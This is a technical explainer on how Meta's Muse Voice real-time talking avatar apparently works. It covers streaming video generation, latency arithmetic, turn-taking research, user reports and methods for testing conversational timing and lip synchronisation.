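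Meta also has a general video generator, Muse Video, which it previewed in July 2026. Muse Video shares the first stage of its training with Muse Image. Published research explains how a company could adapt such a model into a live avatar instead of training one from scratch, but there is no evidence yet that Meta did this.

### Turning a slow video generator into a live one

An ordinary video diffusion model generates a whole clip at once. Every frame can influence every other, including earlier ones, which helps keep the movement consistent. Generating the whole clip at once doesn't work in a call, because the end of the clip depends on words the voice model has not yet generated. It is also slow. Yin, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built CausVid from a model that took 219 seconds to generate 128 frames.

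A streaming model works through the video in chunks. For a talking character, the process looks roughly like this:

1. The system fills the next chunk with random noise and collects the speech tokens for the same stretch of time.
2. The network processes the noise together with the tokens, a picture of the character and stored information about earlier frames. It removes some of the noise.
3. The network repeats this a few times, until the chunk is clean.
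4. A decoder turns the chunk from a compressed form into pixels, and the system sends the frames to the user.
5. The system stores information about the new frames for use in the next chunk.

Frames within a chunk can still influence one another, but the network can't use anything from later chunks.

#### Memory of earlier frames

The system keeps the network's intermediate results for earlier frames in a cache. Without any memory of those frames, the character could tilt its head to the left at the end of one chunk and face forward at the start of the next. The cache also means the network doesn't have to process all the earlier frames again for each chunk, which would take more work with every second of the call. Language models use the same technique to avoid reprocessing a conversation before every word.

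Even a cache soon becomes too large. Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, shrinks the picture by a factor of eight in each direction, combines four frames into one, and then groups the result into two-by-two blocks. For video of Muse's size, each compressed frame would have 28 × 48 = 1,344 blocks. One second of video would have 8,400 blocks, and one minute would have 504,000. A network that kept the whole video in memory would have to compare each new block with all the earlier ones.

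Streaming systems therefore store only the last few seconds in detail, often along with a permanent reference picture. The recent frames keep the motion smooth, and the picture keeps the face consistent. *InteractiveAvatar* (2026) uses separate long-term and short-term visual memories for this reason. It also adds a module that infers the user's intent, because avatars that respond only to sound tend to make well-timed but simple gestures.

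#### From fifty steps to four

A standard diffusion model may need 50 steps to turn noise into a good picture. Distillation uses that model as a teacher to train a second model, the student, to produce similar results in far fewer steps.

CausVid uses a method called distribution matching distillation. The student generates a video, and the training program adds some noise to it, which gives a noisy video *x*. One network estimates how to change *x* so that it looks more like the teacher's videos. A second network estimates how to change it so that it looks more like the student's own. If these two directions are *s*(teacher) and *s*(student), the training program adjusts the student so that its videos move in the direction

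*s*(teacher) − *s*(student).

When the student's videos resemble the teacher's as a group, the two directions cancel out and the student stops changing. It never has to copy a particular video, which would be very hard in four steps.

CausVid trains a student that can use only the past with a teacher that can use the whole clip, so the student learns to produce movement that fits what comes later. Yin and colleagues reduced the number of steps from 50 to four and reached 9.4 frames per second on a single graphics processor (GPU).

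*InteractiveAvatar* uses the same kind of distillation. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their model to follow a nearly straight path from noise to the finished result. A straight path needs fewer corrections, and their system also works with as few as four steps.

### The condition for keeping up

A chunk of *n* frames lasts *n*/25 seconds at Meta's frame rate. Suppose the system takes *T* seconds to make each chunk and starts playback as soon as the first one is ready. Chunk number *k* will then be ready (*k* − 1) × *T* seconds later, and the player will need it after (*k* − 1) × *n*/25 seconds. Every chunk arrives on time if

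*T* ≤ *n*/25.

In a diffusion model, *T* is the number of steps multiplied by the time for each step, plus the time for decoding.

The following numbers are only an illustration, since Meta has not published its own. A chunk of eight frames lasts 8/25 = 0.32 seconds, or 320 milliseconds. With four steps of 60 milliseconds each and 40 milliseconds of decoding, the system needs

4 × 60 + 40 = 280 milliseconds,

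so it keeps up with 40 milliseconds to spare. With 50 steps, it would need

50 × 60 + 40 = 3,040 milliseconds,

or more than three seconds for a third of a second of video. The character would move at fewer than three frames per second.

A reserve of finished video can cover an occasional slow chunk, but it runs out if every chunk takes longer to generate than to play. If each chunk took 360 milliseconds, a reserve of 200 milliseconds would last about two seconds of playback. A larger reserve would also make the character slower to react.

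Longer chunks don't solve the problem either, because they give the system more time but also more frames to generate. They help mainly by spreading some fixed overhead over more frames. The main drawback is that the character can't respond to anything new until the next chunk begins.

#### Using several processors

A company can also divide the work among several GPUs. In the example above, four GPUs could each handle one of the four steps, like workers on an assembly line. Each chunk would still take 280 milliseconds to pass through, but a new one could come out every 60 milliseconds.

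Live Avatar, which researchers at Alibaba and several universities released in December 2025, applies this idea to a model with 14 billion parameters. It reached 20 frames per second on five Nvidia H800 GPUs. *InterDyad* (2026), a paper on generating video of two people in conversation, notes that Live Avatar can change a character's behavior mid-stream in response to a written prompt.

*Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) compares the speeds of several other live systems. The table below lists two of them alongside the systems above and Lemon Slice's model. Self Forcing is a successor to CausVid.

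| System | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| CausVid | 9.4 frames per second | one GPU |
| Self Forcing | 17 frames per second | one Nvidia H100 |
| Live Avatar | 20 frames per second | five Nvidia H800s |
| Lemon Slice | 20 frames per second | one GPU |
| LiveTalk | 24.82 frames per second | not given in the comparison |
| AvatarForcing (Cui and colleagues) | 34 milliseconds per frame, or about 29 per second | not given in the comparison |

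The table shows that 25 frames per second is a demanding but realistic target. LiveTalk comes very close, but at Muse's playback rate it would still fall about 11 frames behind every minute. Developers can avoid this by choosing a lower playback rate. Self Forcing, for example, generates 17 frames per second, which is enough because its video is meant to play at 16. The table doesn't show which system is the most efficient, because they differ in picture size, model size and hardware.

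Muse's frames are also fairly small. Self Forcing's frames, at 832 by 480, have about 16% more pixels. Meta may have chosen a small frame size partly to meet the time limit, or to serve more users with the same hardware.

*AVTR-1* points out that an interactive video call needs new frames all the time, even when the voice agent is silent. A ten-minute call with Muse takes 15,000 frames. Meta has not disclosed how many calls one GPU can handle, but voice-only calls must take considerably less computation if its servers skip the video.

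### Drift in long calls

In a streaming system, each chunk depends partly on frames the model generated earlier, so any mistake in those frames can carry over into the next chunk and grow. If each 320-millisecond chunk came out 0.1% brighter than the one before, the picture would be more than six times as bright after ten minutes, or 1,875 chunks. Real errors don't grow this regularly, but they can make colors too strong, slowly change faces and erase small details.

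Part of the problem is that a model trained to continue real video has only ever started from perfect frames, but in a live call it has to continue its own imperfect ones.

Huang, Li, He and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Self Forcing*. During training, their model generates a video chunk by chunk, continuing from its own output as it will in use. The training program then evaluates the whole video. If an error in the first chunk ruins the third, the model learns to avoid that error or recover from it. Generating videos during training makes the process more complicated, but using only a few denoising steps keeps the computation manageable.

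Live Avatar also keeps a reference picture of the character in the cache and updates it during the stream, so that the model can correct the character's appearance. If the picture were fixed and showed the dog facing forward and smiling, the model might keep returning to that pose, even during a sad conversation.

According to *InterDyad*, recent work on error accumulation has made it possible to generate videos of about a minute in real time. Muse conversations can last much longer. 智东西 quotes a user who sometimes talked to it for more than an hour, though it's unclear from the report whether the avatar was on screen. An hour of video at Meta's frame rate has 90,000 frames.

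Meta could hide some drift by restarting from the original picture at moments such as when the character blinks or the user switches views, but it has not explained how it handles drift. An avatar that applies predicted motion to a fixed 3D model would drift much less, so a face that changed during a long call would be good evidence that Meta generates the frames as video.

### Why listening is harder to animate than speaking

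When Muse speaks, the speech tokens contain much of what the avatar model needs. An "m" requires closed lips, and a loud, excited sentence suggests larger movements. While the user speaks, Muse has no reply yet, so the avatar has no words to match.

A full-duplex voice model would still produce tokens during this time, but most would represent silence, which doesn't indicate whether the character should smile or look concerned. To react sensibly, the avatar model needs another input, such as the user's voice or a signal from the voice model about the mood of the conversation.

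There is also more than one plausible reaction to the same speech. One listener might nod at the end of a sentence, while another might stay still. If half of the listeners in the training data nod by ten degrees and half don't move, a model that minimizes its average squared error will predict a nod of five degrees, which none of them made. Averaging reactions in this way makes the movement stiff and vague. Diffusion models suit the task better because they can generate one plausible reaction each time instead of the average.

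Many earlier systems also had the advantage of working from recordings of both speakers, so they could use what the other person was about to say. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is impossible in a real conversation with a language model. If a user says "I got the job, but they've withdrawn the offer", a live model may generate a smile before it receives the bad news, which a model with the whole recording could avoid.

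Their own system takes a single stream of audio and a label for each frame that marks it as listening or speaking. The label keeps the mouth from moving at the wrong time and smooths the change between turns. But the method depends on another part of the system setting the label correctly, and it seems better suited to clear turns than to a character that says "mm-hm" while the user is still talking.

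*AVTR-1* instead uses two audio inputs. The avatar's own speech controls how it moves while speaking, and the other person's speech controls how it moves while listening. In tests against two other models for two-person conversation, the model did best on picture quality, lip synchronization and listening behavior.

Another approach, Avatar Forcing (Ki, Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2026), uses the user's movements as well as their sound, so the avatar can return a smile or follow a nod. It is a different system from the similarly named one in the table. The avatar tended to react too little, so the researchers trained the model on pairs of better and worse examples, with the worse ones generated by a version that had no information about the user. This taught the model to prefer reactions that depended on what the user did. In a comparison with an earlier system, people preferred Avatar Forcing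 more than 80% of the time.

*Wan-Streamer v0.1* avoids some of the handover between models by using one model for both the conversation and the video. The same network processes the user's speech and generates the character's face, so it can use everything it has processed so far to generate the face. It also animates the character during the pause between listening and speaking, when the character should appear to be thinking. This is particularly important for Muse, because the agent may be working on a task while the user waits. Meta uses two separate models, so the avatar can show that Muse is thinking only if the voice model or the agent sends it a signal.

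Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the avatar model chooses its reactions while the user talks. A simple system could make the character seem attentive by having it blink, tilt its head and nod whenever the user pauses. A more advanced one would react to the user's tone or meaning. The announcement also doesn't mention the user's camera, so there is no reason to think that Muse can respond to the user's facial expressions.

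## How fast the models respond

IT之家, citing Meta, reports that Muse starts to answer about 870 milliseconds after the user stops talking. That is fast for a system that produces a moving face as well as a voice, but about four times the usual gap between two people in conversation. The description of what the figure measures comes from a single sentence in Chinese.

### What the figure covers

IT之家 describes the delay as the time between the user finishing speaking and the first audio and video response being "received". Taken literally, "received" means the reply has reached the user's device, so the 870 milliseconds would include network travel time. The word could also be a loose paraphrase of a measurement made on Meta's servers.

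It is also unclear whether Meta starts timing when the user stops talking or slightly later, when the system decides they have finished. If timing starts at the decision, and the decision takes 200 milliseconds, the user waits 1,070 milliseconds. IT之家's wording suggests that timing starts when the user stops talking.

The first frame of a reply is also hard to identify, because the character is already moving while it listens. Meta presumably means the first frame in which the character speaks.

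IT之家 doesn't specify whether 870 milliseconds is an average, a median or a good result under test conditions. The difference can be large. Suppose that nine replies out of ten take 700 milliseconds and the tenth takes 2,400. The average is

(9 × 700 + 2,400) / 10 = 870 milliseconds,

but the median is 700, and one reply in ten takes almost two and a half seconds. A system that took exactly 870 milliseconds every time would have the same average and would feel much steadier. For this reason, engineers often also report a figure for slow cases, such as the delay that 95% of replies stay under.

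The delay also depends on how many people are using the system, because conversations that share processors may have to wait for them. NVIDIA's *What end-to-end latency should I target for a conversational voice agent* (2026) gives a delay of about 0.79 seconds for the company's own voice system with only one conversation running. IT之家 doesn't say what hardware or load Meta's figure is based on.

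Three other delays fall outside the figure or may do so:

- Voice-only calls could start sooner, because the system has no picture to wait for. IT之家 gives a delay only for sound and picture together.
- A reply that needs a search or another tool can begin on time and still keep the user waiting. If Muse says "Let me check" after 870 milliseconds and gives the answer 20 seconds later, its response time is still 870 milliseconds.
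- When the user interrupts, what matters is how soon Muse stops talking. That involves a different series of steps, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other.

The wait at the start of a call is also separate from the models' response time. @Scale's *Eliminating the Awkward Pause* describes how Meta's engineers shortened this wait for voice calls with a bot. Their app used to request the call first and then open the audio connection. It now does both at once, which saves a network round trip and hundreds of milliseconds. Muse may use the same method, but it would only shorten the time between the tap on the phone icon and the start of the conversation.

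### Where the time could go

No breakdown of Meta's figure is public. The following one is an illustration, with invented numbers that add up to the same total:

1. Detecting the end of speech takes 200 milliseconds. Muse Voice Transcribe's 0.16 seconds for a final transcript would fit within this stage.
2. Network travel takes 100 milliseconds, half for the user's last words to reach the server and half for the reply to come back.
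3. The first speech takes 220 milliseconds. The voice model processes what the user said and generates enough speech tokens for the opening of the reply.
4. The first video chunk takes 280 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of eight frames, four denoising steps and a decoder.
5. The playback buffer takes 70 milliseconds. The phone holds back a little sound and video so that a late packet doesn't cause a gap.

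The total is

200 + 100 + 220 + 280 + 70 = 870 milliseconds.

In this example, the picture accounts for about a third of the delay. Without it, the user would hear the reply after 590 milliseconds.

The slowest stage has changed over the years. In 2024 Tavus, a company that sells video agents, was trying to get the gap between the user's speech and the agent's below one second. Its post *A real time AI video agent with under 1 second of latency* identified the language model as the worst source of delay. That delay depended on how long the model took to produce its first token, regardless of how fast it generated the rest.

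### Which stages can overlap

The sum assumes that each stage waits for the one before it, but a well-designed system runs some of them at the same time.

For example, the voice model could start preparing an answer as soon as the user falls silent, before the system is sure the turn is over. Its 220 milliseconds of work would then overlap with the 200 milliseconds of waiting, so the two stages would take 220 milliseconds instead of 420, and the total would fall to 670. If the user carried on talking, the system would throw the draft away, wasting the computation. An agent like Muse would also have to hold back any action, such as sending an email, until the user had clearly finished.

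Kyutai found a saving that doesn't require guessing. Its speech-to-text model normally runs half a second behind the speaker, so that it can use the next sounds to settle each word. Once the system detects the end of speech, there is no need to wait for that half-second to pass. The server processes the remaining audio at about four times normal speed, which takes

500 / 4 = 125 milliseconds

and saves the other 375.

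Sound and picture can also overlap, depending on what the avatar model needs as input. LiveKit's *Bringing AI avatars to voice agents* describes a common arrangement in which a plugin captures the agent's voice and forwards it to a separate avatar model. That model may need more than the first few milliseconds of audio. In a comment on Product Hunt's *Avaturn Live 2*, the maker of an avatar model explained that generation takes only 80 to 90 milliseconds, but the model adds about 300 milliseconds of delay because it has to look ahead in the audio before producing a frame with the right lip shape.

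The maker called this look-ahead fundamental for any avatar driven by audio. Muse still needs some look-ahead, but it may have a shorter wait because its avatar model works from speech tokens, which a voice model can generate faster than they play. At four times playback speed, the tokens for a 320-millisecond chunk would be ready in 80 milliseconds, instead of the full 320 needed for sound arriving at playback speed.

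Pan (2026) warns in *The Avatar in the Conference Call* that teams often build a voice system that responds in 300 milliseconds, attach a rendering model to the end, and only then find that they have to keep two streams in sync in real time.

### The cost of starting sooner

Meta could cut the response time further by making the first video chunk shorter. In the example above, suppose that each denoising step takes 20 milliseconds plus 5 for every frame, and that decoding also takes 5 milliseconds per frame. A chunk of eight frames takes

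4 × (20 + 40) + 40 = 280 milliseconds,

and a chunk of four frames takes

4 × (20 + 20) + 20 = 180 milliseconds.

With four-frame chunks, the reply would start 100 milliseconds earlier. But each chunk lasts only 160 milliseconds at 25 frames per second, so the system would fall 20 milliseconds further behind with every chunk. After ten seconds of speech it would be 1.25 seconds late. One solution is to make only the first chunk short, if the model can handle chunks of different lengths.

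Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Self Forcing*, on a single Nvidia H100. When their model generated three compressed frames at a time, the first picture appeared after 0.69 seconds and the model reached 17 frames per second. When it generated one at a time, the first picture appeared after 0.45 seconds, but the speed dropped to 8.9 frames per second, too slow to keep up with video that plays at 16.

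Some companies generate very short pieces of video. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) describes conversational characters that Runway's model generates frame by frame. At Muse's frame rate, a system like that would have 40 milliseconds to generate each frame.

Short chunks also help a character that moves while it listens to start speaking sooner, because the avatar model is already generating video when the reply begins. If the model starts a new eight-frame chunk every 320 milliseconds, the first speech tokens wait an average of 160 milliseconds, and at most 320, for the next chunk. Four-frame chunks would halve that wait. The system could also discard the unfinished chunk and start again, but it would then need enough finished video in reserve to avoid a freeze.

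Endpointing after 100 milliseconds of silence instead of 200 would also make every reply start 100 milliseconds sooner. However, a speaker's lips can stay closed for nearly that long in the middle of a word, as for the "p" in "happy". Such a short silence is almost useless as evidence that the speaker has finished, so the system has to judge from the words and intonation. A slower system would be better for some people, because one that wrongly decides the user has finished will talk over them. One user quoted by 智东西 complains that Muse sometimes does this.

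Removing the playback buffer would reduce the total the least, to 800 milliseconds, and any packet that arrived late would then cause a click or a frozen frame. This might be rare on a home connection but would probably happen more often on a walk, one of the situations in which Meta recommends using voice.

### A fast frame rate doesn't mean a fast reply

Companies that sell live avatars often advertise a frame rate, such as Lemon Slice's 20 frames per second, but the rate doesn't measure how soon the first frame appears.

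A model's frame rate doesn't determine how soon it responds. CausVid generates 9.4 frames per second, but its first frames take about 1.3 seconds to appear. In 2024, Tavus's Phoenix-2 model could draw more than 70 frames per second on fairly cheap hardware, yet the company still had to work hard to get the reply under a second because most of the delay came from outside the model.

Even within a video model, the delay is usually much longer than the time per frame. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Real-time Virtual Humans* summarizes research at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, on a model that turns audio into a talking portrait. At 384 by 384 pixels, the model reaches 78 frames per second, or about 13 milliseconds per frame, but its delay is 140 to 215 milliseconds. At 512 by 512 pixels, it slows to 45 frames per second, which is still much faster than Muse needs.

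Adding processors can raise the frame rate without shortening the delay, as in the earlier assembly-line example. *TalkingMachines* (Low and Wang, 2025) connected an audio language model to an 18-billion-parameter video model for FaceTime-style calls. It ran the main video network and the decoder on separate devices, but the first chunk of a reply still has to pass through both.

### How Muse compares with other systems

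Published delays for voice and avatar systems range from well under 200 milliseconds to more than a second. Much of the difference arises because makers measure different things. At the slow end, StreamingMeme's *ZEGOCLOUD details sub-1.5-second AI avatar pipeline* reports a delay below 1.5 seconds for a complete cascade that includes an avatar. Most of the fastest figures cover only the avatar model.

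| System | Reported delay | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Voice (IT之家) | about 870 ms | end of the user's speech to the first sound and picture |
| NVIDIA's voice system (NVIDIA) | about 790 ms | end of the user's speech to the first sound, with one conversation running and no face |
| ZEGOCLOUD's avatar system (StreamingMeme) | under 1,500 ms | speech recognition, text reply, speech synthesis and avatar together |
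| Avatar Forcing (Ki and colleagues) | about 500 ms | the avatar's reaction to the user's sound and movement, without a language model's reply |
| Avaturn Live 2 (Product Hunt) | 300 ms | the avatar model only, without the source of the speech or the network |
| Meituan's portrait model (Quantum Zeitgeist) | 140–215 ms | apparently video generation only |

NVIDIA's figure is the most comparable to Muse's because both are measured from the same starting point. NVIDIA's system is 80 milliseconds faster, but it produces only sound. Muse's figure may also include delay from the public internet, which NVIDIA's may not.

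The last three rows can't show that another system responds faster than Muse. Avaturn's 300 milliseconds begins only when speech reaches the avatar model. If a developer attached that model to NVIDIA's voice system and nothing overlapped, the first picture would appear after about

790 + 300 = 1,090 milliseconds,

plus network travel. By that rough measure, 870 milliseconds for voice and face together is a good result. The calculation ignores differences in hardware and picture quality, so it doesn't establish that Meta's models are better.

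*Built in conversational interactivity* explains that TML-Interaction-Small, the model from Thinking Machines Lab, alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. The 200 milliseconds is how often the model can react. It isn't comparable to a response time, because the model may keep listening for several cycles before it responds.

Moshi's 2024 figure was also 200 milliseconds, and it did describe a delay. Défossez and colleagues calculated a minimum of 160 milliseconds from the design and measured about 200 in practice. But this was the time the model needed to turn incoming sound into outgoing sound, with no picture and no connection to an agent. A full-duplex model can also stay silent for longer.

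All the figures in the table come from the companies or researchers that built the systems. An independent comparison would have to ask each system the same questions over the same network and record what reaches the user's phone. Until someone does this, the figures are enough to place Muse in the same range as a good voice-only system, but not to rank it.

### How quickly people take turns

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured the gaps between human speakers. They used video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Danish and languages of small indigenous communities. They measured the time from the end of a yes-or-no question to the start of the response, so the gap was negative if someone answered before the question ended.

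Across the ten languages, the average gap was about 208 milliseconds. It ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, and was about 236 in English. Speakers in all ten languages tended to avoid both long silences and talking at the same time. They also slowed down for similar reasons. For example, they took longer to respond when they didn't answer the question.

Muse's response time of 870 milliseconds is nearly four times the English average and almost twice the Danish one. The comparison is a little unfair because the human averages are for yes-or-no questions, which are easy to answer. Someone asked "Where should we go in October?" may well need more than a second.

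Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that a speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word. To reply within 200 milliseconds, listeners must therefore predict how the sentence will end and plan their reply while the other person is still talking. A voice assistant that waits for the end of the turn before it starts work can't plan ahead like this, however fast its processors are. To get close to 200 milliseconds, Muse would have to prepare replies while the user is speaking and discard many of them.

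### What a delay does to the listener

Delay matters partly because people read meaning into it. Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) tested this in *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions of "trouble" in conversation*. Participants listened to simulated phone calls in which one friend made a request or gave an opinion and the other replied "sure" or "yeah". The researchers edited the silence before the reply to last 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. With each increase, listeners judged the second friend less willing to help or less in agreement.

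Muse's delay falls between the two longer silences in that experiment. If people judge Muse as they judge a friend, a "sure" that comes after 870 milliseconds will sound slightly reluctant. This might matter when a user rehearses a job interview and tries to read the interviewer's reactions.

Speed also affects how close people feel to each other. In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (2022), Templeton, Chang, Reynolds and colleagues asked pairs of friends and pairs of strangers to talk and then rate how connected they had felt. People felt more connected when responses were faster, and their partner's speed mattered more than their own. The researchers then played recordings to outside listeners, changing only the response times, and the listeners judged the speakers in the faster versions to be more connected. Since the words were the same, only the timing could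 explain the difference.

In *Why are you so slow?*, Schoenenberg, Raake and Koeppe (2014) added transmission delay to phone conversations and found that callers blamed some of its effects on the person at the other end, whom they judged less attentive. A Muse user on a poor mobile connection could make the same mistake and decide that the agent is slow or isn't listening.

All of these experiments involved human speakers, and people may want something different from a machine. *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond?* (Shiwa, Kanda, Imai and colleagues, 2008) tested several response times with a talking robot. Participants liked a one-second delay best, even over an immediate answer. By that standard, 870 milliseconds is almost ideal. But the study took place in Japan in 2008, when few people had had a fluent conversation with a machine, and users accustomed to current voice assistants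 may be less patient.

NVIDIA tells developers that delays below roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds feel immediate, delays of up to a second feel acceptable for an agent that is thinking, and anything longer disrupts the conversation. Muse's figure falls in the middle range, close to the one-second limit. NVIDIA credits these ranges to user experience research without naming a study, so they are more useful as a rule of thumb than as evidence.

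In a second experiment, Shiwa and colleagues had the robot fill the wait with "etto", a Japanese word similar to "well" or "um", and people then minded a long delay less. Muse could also use filler words, and in a video chat the character could gesture. If the character glanced upward or raised a paw to its chin within a few tenths of a second, the user would know that an answer was coming. The avatar model already animates the character while the user talks, so it could start such a gesture before the voice model has any words ready.

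## What users and tests show about quality

Public evidence about the quality of Muse Voice is limited to a journalist's trial, a few users' posts and Meta's own demonstrations. Meta's announcement gives no benchmark score, preference study or comparison with a rival for either model. The figures that IT之家 attributes to Meta cover speed and picture size. Searches up to early December 2026 found no independent measurements.

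### Accounts from people who used it

Jay Peters of The Verge found that Muse replied quickly, with occasional pauses, and that the avatar felt "a little uncanny". The pauses are consistent with Meta's figure of about 870 milliseconds, since a low average can include some long waits.

智东西 collected reactions from X on the day of the launch. One user interrupted a character, Donna, to ask which button turned the voice feature on. Donna said there was no need to apologize and went on explaining. The user thought the exchange still felt natural. Another user praised the choice of voices, the match between voice and picture, and how Muse handled background noise.

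The main complaint came from the user whose calls sometimes lasted more than an hour. Besides cutting in, Muse often repeated itself after an interruption. The system may delete too much of an interrupted answer from its record of the conversation. The voice model would then have no trace of some sentences the user had already heard, and might generate them again. This is a guess, but it would explain why the problem stood out to someone who made long calls every day.

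Meta's demonstrations show Muse following up on what people tell it. In a practice interview, a user mentioned ten years in sales, an MBA and a coffee business, and Muse advised starting with the coffee business because it showed initiative. When Alexandr Wang rehearsed the talk about his memes, the dog playing his boss asked whether he had made them during working hours. But Meta and its executives chose which recordings to publish, so the clips can't show how often calls go this well.

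Two longer reviews deal mainly with Muse as an agent. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026) compared Muse with Dots, OpenAI's rival agents, and preferred Muse for now, partly because it was free while Dots required a subscription starting at $100 a month. Radochia got an orange cat as an avatar just by asking. Muse also found hotels within budget for a drive to Florida, though Radochia wouldn't yet trust it to book them.

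Bell (2026), in *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, was more skeptical after a couple of weeks. Bell described a general view that Muse can push its way into conversations, defer too much to the user and create busywork, all problems that a faster voice or a better face wouldn't fix.

A short trial can reveal a fault but can't show that faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer has 20 exchanges with Muse and none goes wrong. If the true failure rate were 14%, the chance of such a clean run would still be

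0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. The reviewer could therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 exchanges without a failure, and they would need to include noisy rooms, different accents and weak connections.

### Testing the conversation

*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests voice models by playing them recorded speech and recording their responses. The tests cover pauses in mid-turn, the ends of turns, interruptions, and stretches of speech during which a listener might say "mm-hm".

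Their main measure is the takeover rate, which is how often the model starts a real reply instead of staying silent or making a short listener sound. The rate should be low when the user has only paused and high when the user has finished. Neither result means much alone, because a model that talked all the time would score perfectly on finished turns.

On recordings of real conversations, Moshi took over in 98% of the pauses and after 94% of the finished turns, so it barely distinguished between the two. Google's Gemini Live was better at telling them apart. It took over in 31% of the pauses, but after only 66% of the finished turns, and it took an average of 1.3 seconds to reply, compared with Moshi's 0.27.

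Speed was also a poor indicator of how well the models handled interruptions. Moshi responded in about a quarter of a second, but a language model rated its new answers only 0.8 out of 5 for relevance. Gemini Live took 1.2 seconds and scored 3.4.

Those results are for models from early 2025 or earlier. Roy and colleagues later reported that PersonaPlex, their model built on Moshi, answered about nine in ten finished turns and took over in fewer than half of the pauses.

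In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recorded telephone calls between people to predict when a speaker would yield, continue or get an "mm-hm" from the listener. They then had people talk to Moshi and to a cascade, and used the model to judge the timing of each system's decisions. The systems sometimes failed to speak up when they should have, interrupted too aggressively and rarely produced listener sounds. This method works on live conversations, but its standard is how people talk to each other on the telephone, and users may want an assistant to interrupt less than a friend would.

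Lin and colleagues have since extended their benchmark in two ways that are relevant to Muse:

- Version 1.5 adds speech that the model should usually ignore, such as the user talking to someone else in the room. It also checks whether the model responds to an interruption or resumes its old answer, which is close to the complaint about repetition.
- Version 2 replaces the fixed recordings with an automated examiner that holds a conversation over several turns. Its tasks include correcting an earlier request and keeping track of the people and things under discussion. The full-duplex systems in the test often had trouble with both.

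Muse Realtime Voice has no API, so nobody outside Meta can easily run these tests on it. A tester could play the recordings into the web or Mac version of the app and record the output. The network would distort the measured delays but affect the takeover rates less. The tester would also need a new account for each run, because Muse can remember earlier conversations.

A test of the whole product would also have to check the agent's work, because a model could time every reply perfectly and still get the task wrong. For example, the tester could ask for a hotel on Friday, change the date to Saturday while the search was running, and see which date Muse used.

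### Testing the moving picture

The usual test of lip synchronization relies on SyncNet, which Chung and Zisserman introduced in *Out of Time* (2016). It consists of two neural networks. One turns five frames of a mouth into a list of numbers, *v*, and the other does the same for the matching 0.2 seconds of sound, giving *a*. In training, the lists move closer together when the sound and picture match and further apart when they don't. A tester can then calculate the distance

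|*v* − *a*|

throughout a video and take the average. A lower number means better synchronization.

A good score doesn't prove that the lips look real. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal et al., 2020) reported an average distance of 6.39 for its generated videos on one test set and 6.74 for the real ones. A lower distance is better, so the generated videos outscored the real ones, even though generated lips can't match speech better than the speaker's own. The researchers had trained their system with a network similar to SyncNet, so it had learned to produce lips that score well on that kind of network.

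SyncNet also learned from human faces. Its score for Wang's dog would be nearly meaningless, and Jolly might cause the same problem.

For picture quality, researchers often use the Fréchet video distance, which compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A neural network first reduces each video to a list of features. If there were only one feature, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* in each set, the distance would be

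(*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)².

The full version does the same for hundreds of features and also compares how they vary together. It can detect blur, flicker or a lack of variety. But the calculation doesn't include the sound, so shuffling the soundtracks among the videos wouldn't change the score. Testers would also struggle to find real footage to compare with a cartoon animal.

Neither measure can detect when a character grins while delivering bad news. SyncNet processes only the mouth, a fifth of a second at a time, and the grin may look sharp. After testing more than 20 products, a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, similarly concluded that a character stops seeming real when its voice sounds excited but its face doesn't react.

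Gestures are especially hard for a live system. *MIBURI* (Mughal, 2026) reports that existing conversational characters often move stiffly and with little variety, while methods that produce more natural gestures tend to need speech that hasn't happened yet. Its system generates gestures and facial expressions without that future speech, but people would still need to judge their quality.

*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Nagy, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) compared systems that generate gestures, using a simple test of whether the gestures suited the speech. People watched two clips with the same speech. In one, the character made the movements the system had generated for that speech, and in the other, it made movements from a different part of the conversation. The movement was equally natural in both clips, so people could reliably pick the right one only if the gestures suited the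 words.

A few systems moved almost as naturally as recorded humans. On the matching test, however, most did only slightly better than chance, far behind real human movement. Even the best systems barely beat chance when tested on whether the character's movements suited the other person's behavior. That result is directly relevant to Meta's promise of an avatar that reacts as it listens, although the systems in the study are three years old.

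Someone could run the same test on recordings of Muse by swapping the picture between a cheerful answer and a sad one. They would have to cover the character's mouth, because mismatched lip movements would reveal the swap.

### Tavus's test with human judges

Tavus reported in October 2026 that 48% of people on live video calls thought its Griffin model was a real person. A live call is a demanding test because the person can interrupt, change the subject or ask the character to turn its head. Tavus was testing its own model and had an interest in reporting a high number.

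The percentage also needs to be compared with how often people judge real callers to be human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a study of five-minute text conversations, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human only 67% of the time. If people on Tavus's calls doubted real callers just as often, 48% would be impressive, but if they almost never did, Griffin would still be fairly easy to tell from a human.

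Expectations also affect how people judge what they see. Someone who has no reason to suspect an AI may blame a strange smile on a bad connection, while someone looking for signs of AI is more likely to notice an odd blink. The precision of the result depends on the number of participants. The margin of error around 48% would be about 10 percentage points either way with 100 people and about 3 with 1,000.

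A better test for most of Muse's characters would be whether they still look like the same character after an hour, and whether users can tell from their faces that they are listening, thinking or waiting for an answer. Whether users mistake them for human callers is the wrong test, because a character such as the small white dog in a green coat is clearly not human, however well it moves.

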